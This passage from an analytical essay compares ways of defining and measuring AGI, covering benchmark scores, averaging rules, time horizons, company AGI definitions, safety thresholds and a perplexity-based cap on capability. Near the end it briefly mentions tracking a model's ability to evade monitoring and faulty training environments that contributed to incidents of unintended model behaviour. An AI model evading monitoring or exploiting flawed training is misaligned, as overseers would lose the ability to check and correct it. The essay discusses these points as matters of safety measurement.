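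| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
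| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 more than doubled GPT-4's total score but gained no points in either kind of long-term memory. Both models scored zero for storage, which means that neither had an appreciable ability to learn from recent experience and keep what it learned.

The standard is higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. A score of 100% requires mastery of every domain, which Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish from merely having a college degree. Many graduates would presumably fall short. The test leaves out physical skills and isn't meant to predict which jobs machines will take over.

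In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. OpenAI has replaced GPT-5 several times since it scored 57%, so that score is a poor guide to how the latest systems would do. Hendrycks and colleagues designed the tasks so that anyone could grade a model by hand, but two graders might disagree, especially on whether a system that searches its own old notes has a long-term memory.

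### Does a theory of people fit machines?

Psychologists can use short tests because human abilities tend to be correlated. Someone who does well on 20 vocabulary questions probably knows many other words and is more likely than average to reason well. A machine may have trained on those questions, and its abilities may not be correlated in the same way. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026) calls the use of human ability tests to benchmark AI "fundamentally misleading".

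Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial answer. Their definition specifies kinds of task instead of a fixed set of questions, so testers can keep writing new questions, and solving the published examples doesn't count as solving the task. They also cite research showing that many abilities of AI systems rise together with the computing power used in training. But that trend across models doesn't show that a particular model's good vocabulary score predicts anything about its memory.

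Morris and colleagues warn of an "anthropomorphization trap", in which testers look only for human-like strengths and weaknesses and miss abilities that people lack. This is a problem for an institute looking for dangers, but less so for a definition of human-level AI, which doesn't need to include superhuman skills. Hendrycks and colleagues defend using humans as the model, arguing that people are the only existing example of general intelligence.

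A harder objection concerns which workarounds the framework allows. It treats long context and web search as capability contortions that hide poor memory. Yet a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers is also using its strength in writing to make up for its inability to do many dependent steps in a single pass. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in a mode that can include such reasoning. If they accept this reasoning because it works, they should also accept long context on any job where long context works.

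The weights are also a choice, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. The domain that includes drawing circles quickly with a mouse counts as much as all of mathematics. If long-term memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine domains shared the remaining 70% equally, GPT-5's score would drop from 57% to 44%.

### What a single zero does to the total

Suppose a machine scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth. The arithmetic mean is 90%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is 0%, and so is the minimum. These rules belong to one family, the generalised means:

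Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p)

The s values are the domain scores, and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when p is 1, the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the harmonic mean when p is −1. As p falls toward negative infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) averages Mₚ over every value of p from −1 to 1 instead of choosing a single p. On a graph of Mₚ against p, this average is the area under the curve between −1 and 1, divided by 2. The last column of the table shows this coherence score for four imaginary machines.

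| Ten domain scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 100%, one at 50% | 95% | 93% | 91% | 50% | 93% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% | 10% | 77% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 36% |
| All ten at 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The mediocre all-rounder in the bottom row comes last on the arithmetic mean but first on the minimum. The rules differ because they make different assumptions about how abilities work together:

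- The arithmetic mean treats abilities as separate and interchangeable, so brilliance at maths can pay for a poor memory.
- The geometric mean suits a job with ten stages that must all succeed. If each score is the chance of getting through one stage, the chance of finishing is their product.
- The harmonic mean suits a job with ten equal parts done at different speeds, where the slowest part takes up most of the time.
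- The minimum assumes that every job needs every ability.

Hendrycks and colleagues seem torn between these views. They use the arithmetic mean, but they compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, which would justify a score closer to the minimum. They also warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a form of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing the full profile of scores alongside the total.

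Fourati calculates coherence scores of 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5, using an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5. To keep the formula from breaking down, Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of the human level, which is why GPT-5's geometric mean appears as 16% instead of 0%. Using a millionth of a millionth would give the same model about 4%, and using a hundredth would give it about 39%. The coherence score is much less sensitive to this choice, and GPT-5 would still get about 22% with a true zero.

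Fourati also simulates a model identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30% for memory storage. The arithmetic mean rises by only three points, while the geometric mean jumps to about 55%. A developer trying to raise the geometric mean would therefore work on memory first, which is probably the right priority.

Fourati supports the measure by noting that GPT-5's score of 24% is close to its 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. This is weak evidence, because percentages on two unrelated scales can easily be close by chance.

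The results of strict rules also depend heavily on how finely testers divide the abilities. GPT-5's 40% for visual processing is an average that includes zeros for visual reasoning and for scanning a complex picture. When Fourati applies a weighted geometric mean within each domain, visual processing falls to about 1% and on-the-spot reasoning falls from 70% to 19%. Any person would also score close to zero on some narrow skill, so nobody would count as generally intelligent if the overall score were the minimum across thousands of skills.

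Otto, who relied on a notebook because of Alzheimer's disease, shows what is wrong with both extremes. Without the notebook, he would score very low on memory storage, but it would be strange to conclude that he had no general intelligence. However, he would struggle in most jobs, and an arithmetic mean of 90% would not reflect that.

A definition based on work would do better to combine abilities within each job and then count jobs. Within one job, the weakest ability that the job requires often decides the result. A translator hardly needs a sense of rhythm, but a payroll clerk who forgets last week's instructions will fail. Simply counting jobs is reasonable because an employer can give the machine the jobs it does well and give people the rest. Testers would mark each job as matched or not and report the share matched. A machine with no lasting memory would then fail most jobs that run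 for more than a day or two, whatever its average across domains.

Besides hiding zeros, a single total can hide which model is better at a particular kind of work. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch AI's overall capabilities index. Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 on the software part of the index, so a company that chose a programming assistant by overall score would pick the one that scores lower on software.

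### Time horizons outside software

Uneven abilities can also be measured in human time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated 50% time horizons from nine existing benchmarks, using the same kind of curve as for software tasks.

| Domain | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, maths contests and science questions | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
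| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | Not applicable |

Video has no meaningful time horizon because longer videos were barely harder for the models. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. In computer use, models were about two years behind their performance in software. METR called any single benchmark's result fairly noisy because many of the human times were estimates and most leaderboards gave only an overall score.

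The gap in computer use probably overstates the difference in difficulty. Fithian found that difficulty stays roughly flat for software tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long. If that is true outside software too, much of the distance between a two-minute horizon and a 100-minute one is easy to cross.

Computer use was still a weak point in 2026. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports results for GPT-5.5 on 108 realistic computer tasks, where one missed step counts as a failure. The model completed 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, 17% of those that take between 90 and 137 minutes, and none of those longer than 163 minutes. On the NanoGPT speedrun, which involves improving an AI training program, the same model kept up with people until the budget reached the equivalent of about 15 hours of their work. The two measures are not directly comparable, but the model failed most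 of even the shortest office tasks despite being able to improve the training program.

Because time horizons differ so much between domains, a single number of hours cannot represent a system's general ability. A definition that uses human time should require the system to reach the chosen horizon in each of several domains, or state the share of domains in which it must do so.

### Humanity's First Exam

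Most benchmarks measure the hardest tasks a model can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) instead collects easy questions that models get wrong. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four. The questions in a family differ in details, such as names or layout, but require the same skill. Kelly and colleagues kept a family only if at least three of four people had solved its original question without tools, typically in about a minute. They ran each of 18 models six times on every question, also without tools. From those runs they calculated the chance of a correct answer on one try and the chance of 16 correct answers in a row, four on each question in a family.

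| Model | One try | All 16 tries | All 16, maths and algorithms | All 16, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |

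The top five models scored 96% to 98% on one try but averaged 86% when all 16 tries had to succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 16 times in a row on 92.4% of questions. Its 97.8% success rate on single tries would have produced only 70% if its failures had been scattered at random, but they were concentrated on a few questions. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Some failures came from safety filters rather than mistakes. The filters blocked 0.6% of Fable 5.2's attempts, which lowered its score by 2.5 points.

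The exam doesn't show that people are more reliable than these models. On the final set of original questions, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models. Nobody asked them to answer each question 16 times, and if their mistakes were random, they would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. The choice of questions also put the models at a disadvantage, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed.

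The exam is better evidence of jaggedness. Models tended to be less accurate on the kinds of question that people answered more accurately, with a correlation of −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were easy for people but among the models' weakest areas. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses in models.

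### Do scaffolds fill the gaps?

A scaffold makes a model's profile more even if it helps most where the model is weakest compared with people, and less even if it helps most where the model is already strong. Suppose a model's z-scores are 2 for maths and −1 for vision, so that J is 1.5. Lifting vision to 0 or maths to 3 would raise the average by the same 0.5, but the first would reduce J to 1 and the second would increase it to 2.

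The clearest case of a scaffold making up for a model's weakness is the Provider Adapter, which raised GPT-6 Astra to the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3. The model had struggled to retain information between turns, and software can largely do that for it. Mouse clicks may be a similar case. The original OSWorld paper traced 75% of failures to inaccurate clicks, which METR suggests could reflect poor tools. But models were about as far behind humans on WebArena, where they can read the page's underlying structure, so clicking was probably not the whole problem.

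Other scaffolds have made results less even. Duke University's early scaffold for ARC-AGI-3 greatly improved Claude Opus 4.6's results on one game and made no difference on another. Larger token budgets can have similarly uneven effects, as they helped models far more in expert mathematics than in medicine.

Extra reasoning had an equally lopsided effect on *Humanity's First Exam*. With low effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's chance of 16 correct answers in a row was 55% in maths and algorithms and 67% in vision. High effort raised these to 98% and 70%, so a 12-point lead for vision became a 28-point lead for maths and algorithms. The model had a larger reasoning budget, not a new scaffold, but many scaffolds work partly by giving a model more steps to reason in.

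These results suggest that a scaffold can make up for a weakness when it turns the task into one the model already does well. For example, a model can read notes instead of remembering, or write a program instead of doing the arithmetic itself. This is harder when a model misjudges where things are in a picture, because every later step relies on that judgment. Software that enlarges part of the image might still help. The exam banned tools, so its results don't rule this out.

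Another approach is to combine models whose weaknesses differ, as *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) suggests. This can work only if the system can identify the most reliable model for each task. It would help less with vision, where most leading models share a weakness. In one family of spatial questions on Humanity's First Exam, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

Most studies of scaffolds use one benchmark at a time, so they can't show how a scaffold changes a whole profile of abilities. Morris and colleagues note that testers can measure jaggedness for the model alone or for the complete system with its tools. Doing both, on the same broad set of tasks and with one general scaffold, would show the change directly. If the average rose and J fell, the scaffold would have improved the weak abilities, and if both rose, it would mostly have improved the strong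 ones.

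## AI companies' levels and thresholds

AI companies use the word AGI in research plans, contracts and safety policies. Their definitions usually give more detail about how good a machine must be than about the conditions for testing it.

### DeepMind's Levels of AGI

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets out Google DeepMind's best-known scheme, which grades performance and generality separately. A narrow system does one kind of task, while a general one does a wide range and can also learn new skills and recognise when to ask a person for help. The same five performance levels apply to both kinds of system. *AGI Defined*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes them as follows.

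| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or slightly better |
| 2. Competent | Better than 50% of skilled people |
| 3. Expert | Better than 90% of skilled people |
| 4. Virtuoso | Better than 99% of skilled people |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all of them |

DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, was at level 5 in 2023, but only as a narrow system. The chatbots of the time were general systems at level 1, or "emerging AGI". Under this scheme, a claim that AGI has arrived means little unless it includes a level.

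A separate scale covers autonomy, from tools that automate parts of a task under human control to agents that act independently. Better performance makes more autonomy possible but doesn't require it. In the login example, the model's autonomy depended on the set-up people chose. The same model was close to a tool when someone pasted in the code and an agent when it worked in a loop.

The percentiles are precise, but *AGI Defined* points out that the scheme has no list of tasks and no method for choosing them. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues instead asked researchers to develop a "living benchmark" to which people could keep adding tasks. They also left open whether the people in the comparison should have tools, including AI tools, and suggested that this may depend on the task. For example, comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has no modern safety aids makes little sense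 if most drivers have them. The levels don't specify how much time the people get or what budget the machine gets.

Shane Legg, a co-author of the levels, has since made a simpler distinction between minimal AGI, which can do the cognitive things we would typically expect of a person, and full AGI, which can do everything human minds can do, including the work of exceptional scientists and artists. The distinction is useful because people often confuse the two, and a machine could match an ordinary office worker years before it could match Einstein. But a tester must still decide which tasks we would typically expect a person to do, how much time to give and how many failures to allow.

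### Ten faculties and a human sample

DeepMind's more recent proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to a test. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

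Testers would give the same range of private tasks for each faculty to the machine and to a large, representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. They would report the percentage of people the machine beats on each faculty. An outside party would check the tasks and the results.

This general sample differs greatly from the skilled adults in the earlier levels. Suppose one adult in 50 is a lawyer. A machine that scores slightly higher on a law test than everyone except the lawyers would be at the 98th percentile of the general sample but below every lawyer. A "99th percentile" result could therefore mean virtuoso ability when the comparison is with skilled adults, but only a beginner's ability when it is with the general sample.

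According to Burnell and colleagues, a machine that beats the median person on all ten faculties is likely to do well in many real-world settings. If scores on the faculties followed a bell curve and every pair had a correlation of 0.5, only one person in 11 would be above the median on all ten, so most adults would fail a test meant to represent the middle of the human range. This is not necessarily a mistake, since a company can hire different people for different jobs, but the standard describes an unusually well-rounded person.

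The framework is unusually explicit about tools and scaffolds. Burnell and colleagues want testers to evaluate the whole system, including any built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work and the parts may not be separable. They admit that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its scaffold, as if a person became more intelligent when given a calculator. They also note that search can spoil a memory test, but they leave such cases to each test's designers. Their only minimum rule is that human participants must have the same tools as the AI system.

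The framework is more permissive about memory than *A Definition of AGI*, which treats long context and search as ways of hiding a missing ability. Burnell and colleagues assess only how well a system keeps track of information over time, not how it does so. A system that reliably found the manager's remark about night staff in its own notes would presumably get credit for remembering it.

The framework measures speed separately because speed depends partly on hardware and networks. A system that fixes a bug in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours, even if the fixes are equally good. But the framework sets no limit on money or tokens, so two testers could both follow it and give the same model very different budgets.

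Nobody can yet produce a full profile. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Many good tests of other abilities are public, so models may have trained on them.

### OpenAI's charter and its five levels

OpenAI's charter requires AGI to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". *AGI Defined* jokes that in the early 1900s, when farming made up 70% of the world's work, this would have described the internal combustion engine. The joke is a little unfair, because the charter also requires a "highly autonomous" system and a tractor needs a driver. But the set of valuable work does change when machines take over some of it, so a definition based on paid work needs to specify a date as well as a list of jobs. If a machine did 60% of today's paid tasks, their price would fall and people would move to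 other work. Ten years later, the same machine might do only a minority of what people pay for.

In 2024 OpenAI also gave its staff a five-level scale, which Bloomberg reported that July. The levels are chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. Reasoners solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools. Agents can act for a user over several days, innovators help invent things, and a system at the top level can do the work of a whole organisation.

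The scale mixes different kinds of progress. The second level concerns ability compared with a person, the third concerns how long the system can work alone, and the fifth concerns scale and coordination. A system needn't reach the levels in order. The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem produced a major invention and worked somewhat like an organisation, yet people still decided which problems the agents should pursue. The second level is unusual because it specifies that the people work without tools, but it doesn't specify whether the machine must too.

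OpenAI's more recent plans use the term AGI without defining it. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) list three goals: an automated AI researcher, faster economic growth and "a personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. They expect that by March 2028 AI systems may do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research alongside its staff, but give no number.

A personal AGI would have to run on a much smaller budget than the systems behind OpenAI's most impressive results. The Navier–Stokes run cost about $6.5 million at public prices, and nobody could spend that much on each of eight billion people. If "personal AGI" means the ability an ordinary customer can afford, testers should measure the system at a customer's budget.

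OpenAI has been more specific about superintelligence. In a 2026 policy document, it defined the term as AI that can outperform "the smartest humans even when they are assisted by AI", according to gentic.news. This definition lets the humans use AI, a question most definitions of AGI ignore, but it also needs to specify which AI. If the humans can use the superintelligent system itself, they can submit its answer, and the system can do no better than tie. It can outperform them only if they have a weaker assistant or make its answers worse.

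### The Microsoft clause

The definition of AGI has also had legal consequences. Under the original terms of OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI could withhold from Microsoft any models that reached AGI. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had agreed to define AGI as systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profit.

A court could apply a profit test more easily than a phrase like "most economically valuable work", but profit is a poor measure of ability. A company could earn $100 billion from a narrow system that excels at placing advertisements. A system that matched people at every desk job might earn far less if competitors sold similar ones at cost. Like a wage cap, the test also depends on prices, which can change while the model stays the same. It specifies none of the nine conditions listed at the start.

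OpenAI and Microsoft changed their arrangement in October 2025. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. A declaration would also matter less than before, because Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI. Some payments and research rights still depended on the panel's verdict.

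A panel prevents one party from deciding alone when the clause applies, but it still needs a definition. Three honest experts could disagree about which of GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores counts, 62.7% or 99.9%. The companies' announcement didn't include a test for the panel to apply.

### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, avoids the term AGI and instead describes "powerful AI" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. His description covers more of the practical conditions than most companies' definitions of AGI do.

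Powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, such as biology, mathematics, programming and writing. It has every interface available to a person working remotely, including text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It can complete tasks on its own that would take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to. It has no body but can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

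Amodei also says that the computers used to train the model could run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and that the copies could work separately or together. Of these definitions, this one comes closest to specifying a machine budget. At ten times human speed, a million copies would do ten million person-weeks of work in a week, or about 200,000 person-years.

The comparison with a Nobel Prize winner is therefore misleading on its own, because it describes only what one copy has to beat. The whole system resembles a large country's research workforce, so n is in the millions in the terms of Ngo's (t,n)-AGI. A company could build a model that beats one outstanding person without having such a workforce, if each copy were too expensive to run widely.

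Amodei doesn't specify the scaffold. His description of a system that asks for clarification and works for weeks suggests a general-purpose one, because engineers could hardly write a new scaffold for every assignment. But a strict tester would need to know whether human-written software plans the work and coordinates the system's copies.

### The conditions side by side

The table compares the definitions on the conditions that earlier experiments found could change a result most.

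| Definition | People compared | Human time | Machine's tools and scaffold | Machine budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | "Humans" | Not stated | Covers "systems", so a scaffold can count | Not stated |
| OpenAI's five levels | People with doctorates and no tools, at level 2 only | Several days of work, at level 3 only | Not stated | Not stated |
| Levels of AGI | Skilled adults above level 1 | Not stated | Left open | Not stated |
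| Minimal and full AGI | A typical person, or the best people | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| DeepMind's ten faculties | Representative adults with a high-school education | Same test conditions as the machine | Whole system, with the same tools for people | Not stated |
| Powerful AI | Nobel Prize winners | Tasks of hours to weeks | All the interfaces of a remote worker, scaffold not stated | Enough computers for millions of copies |

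The ARC Prize Foundation's definition has a similar gap. It concerns how efficiently a system learns but doesn't specify which resource "efficiently" refers to.

The empty budget column matters most, because raising the token limit alone lengthened the leading models' time horizon about sevenfold on the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tasks. A company's model could therefore meet or miss most of these definitions depending on how much the company chooses to spend on the test.

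### Thresholds for automating AI research

Safety policies need firmer thresholds, because a company is supposed to act when its models cross one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy both include thresholds for AI that automates AI research, because such automation could make later models improve faster than people can check them.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has two such thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, it helps produce new generations of models in a fifth of the time they would have taken in 2024.

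The lower threshold in the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy is the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at Anthropic. The higher one is the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically, defined as fitting two years of progress at the average 2018–2024 rate into one year. Anthropic estimated that effective computing power, which also counts gains from better methods, grew about 35-fold a year in that period, so two years of progress is 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold.

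Thresholds based on the speed of research avoid some of the arguments about AGI. They measure what the whole company achieves, so no one has to separate the model from its scaffold. But by the time a company has sustained a fivefold speed-up for several months, it has been using the dangerous ability for just as long. An early warning has to come from tests of the model, which raise all the problems of elicitation again.

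Both policies address elicitation. OpenAI's framework has testers use the highest system settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, where needed. Anthropic's policy has testers consider how much capability a realistic attacker could add with better prompts, a scaffold or further training. It also calls for a new assessment after six months of accumulated improvements in elicitation, even if the model hasn't changed.

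These rules call for a different setup from the fixed scaffold that seemed best for testing a claim of AGI. A safety team that followed them would use GPT-6 Astra's higher score on ARC-AGI-3, while an employer whose own software resembled the minimal scaffold might reasonably use the lower one. An AI company may therefore need to report that a model has passed the company's safety threshold but doesn't yet match people at most work.

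### Limits based on perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a threshold that doesn't depend on scaffolds. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that companies should compare models by their perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. He sees the methods that developers apply after a model learns to predict as mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from that much simpler process.

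Companies measure perplexity after pretraining, when a model has learned to predict a very large body of text but has not yet gone through reinforcement learning, the stage in which it practises solving problems and gets rewarded for success. Testers show the model text it has never seen and record the probability p it gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens, the formula is:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

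Log-perplexity is also called the pretraining loss, and lower is better. With natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.99 means a perplexity of e^0.99, or about 2.7, so on average the model's uncertainty is equal to that of a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

GPT-3.5 scored roughly that, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI reported that a model scoring about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and the company expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. The test text came from OpenAI's own code.

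*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and about five months at the recent one.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a policy based on the measure. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. Companies could pass each limit only after showing they had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post doesn't specify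 where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

The proposal's limits are also supposed to be relative to people, but a log-perplexity of 0.70 doesn't show how a model compares with a person at any job. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", but an IQ score gets its meaning from other people's scores, and OpenAI has proposed no such human scale for perplexity. As the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked when OpenAI published the numbers, nobody could have predicted from them alone which abilities would appear at which point.

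### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve, offered to work on shared measures, and called loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he saw three drawbacks to using loss as a limit.

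The most serious problem with a limit based on loss is that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

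Time horizons show the same gap on a larger scale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's perplexity figures hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Yet METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5, which came out between those two, was about 61 times its estimate for GPT-4, and perplexity alone would not have shown most of that increase.

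Kaplan's next objection is that companies could cheat by changing the training in ways that made the loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. If a model never uses the letter Z and gives it a probability of zero, a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite, however capable it is. Auditors would easily spot that trick, but they would probably miss some subtler ones.

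He still worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models behave in ways nobody intended. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much open-weight models improve without better pretraining. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did among the best open-weight models overall (confidence interval 35% to 75%). If leading companies' models behaved the same way, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result carries over directly, because companies under a cap would put more effort into everything the cap didn't cover.

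Pachocki had acknowledged some of these problems. His post lists advances outside pretraining among the challenges and proposes limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so Kaplan's objections apply more to using perplexity alone than to Pachocki's proposal. Larsen and colleagues think current pretraining may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They also worry that companies would stockpile unused improvements and catch up quickly once a limit was loosened. They still favour the proposal because even an incomplete limit would gain time and could be extended later.

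### What perplexity leaves out

Perplexity comes unusually close to measuring the model alone, because the test involves no tools, agent loop, conversation or engineers adjusting the prompt. Unlike benchmarks, it doesn't run out of hard questions. It can also be measured before a company spends money turning the model into a product.

The score still depends on test conditions, including the text used and the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. With longer tokens, the model makes fewer but harder guesses. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz isn't sure that the published figures correct for this. OpenAI also used only a small amount of test text, and Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be partly an artefact of measurement. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that readers can compare the shapes of the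 two companies' curves but not their heights, because Anthropic measures loss on different data and in different units. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fix this fairly easily by testing every company's models on the same text.

No such fix would make perplexity a test of AGI, because every condition that decides whether a machine can do a person's job comes into play after perplexity is measured. A model's pretraining score is the same whether it later gets a budget of ten dollars or ten million, and whether it gets a blank prompt or a full computer. GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 with the same perplexity. Written reasoning greatly improves what models can do, but it doesn't lower their perplexity.

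A threshold based on the computing power used in training would have a similar weakness. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and many used far fewer. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would not have covered them.

Alongside loss, Kaplan proposes tracking a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer than loss to what a safety institute needs to know. But anyone who measures them has to choose the tasks, the budget, the tools and the scaffold, and if two companies choose differently, their results will be as hard to compare as their loss curves.

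## Forecasters' milestones

A forecast of AGI combines a definition with a date, and changing only the definition can move the date by decades. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. They asked some about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked others about "full automation of labor", reached when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

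| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

### A 69-year puzzle

These dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Full automation should therefore arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence, yet the researchers put it 69 years later. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than 60 years.

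Grace and colleagues don't know why the two groups answered differently. The people asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. That may have made them think of everything a job involves, whereas "every task" is easy to accept in the abstract. Also, only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

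The forecasts depended on how the question was asked, even when the definition stayed the same. Half the researchers gave a year for each fixed probability, and the other half gave a probability for each fixed year. For machines that can do every task, the 50% point was 17 years away among researchers who gave years and 34 years away among those who gave probabilities. The published date of 2047 combines both sets of answers.

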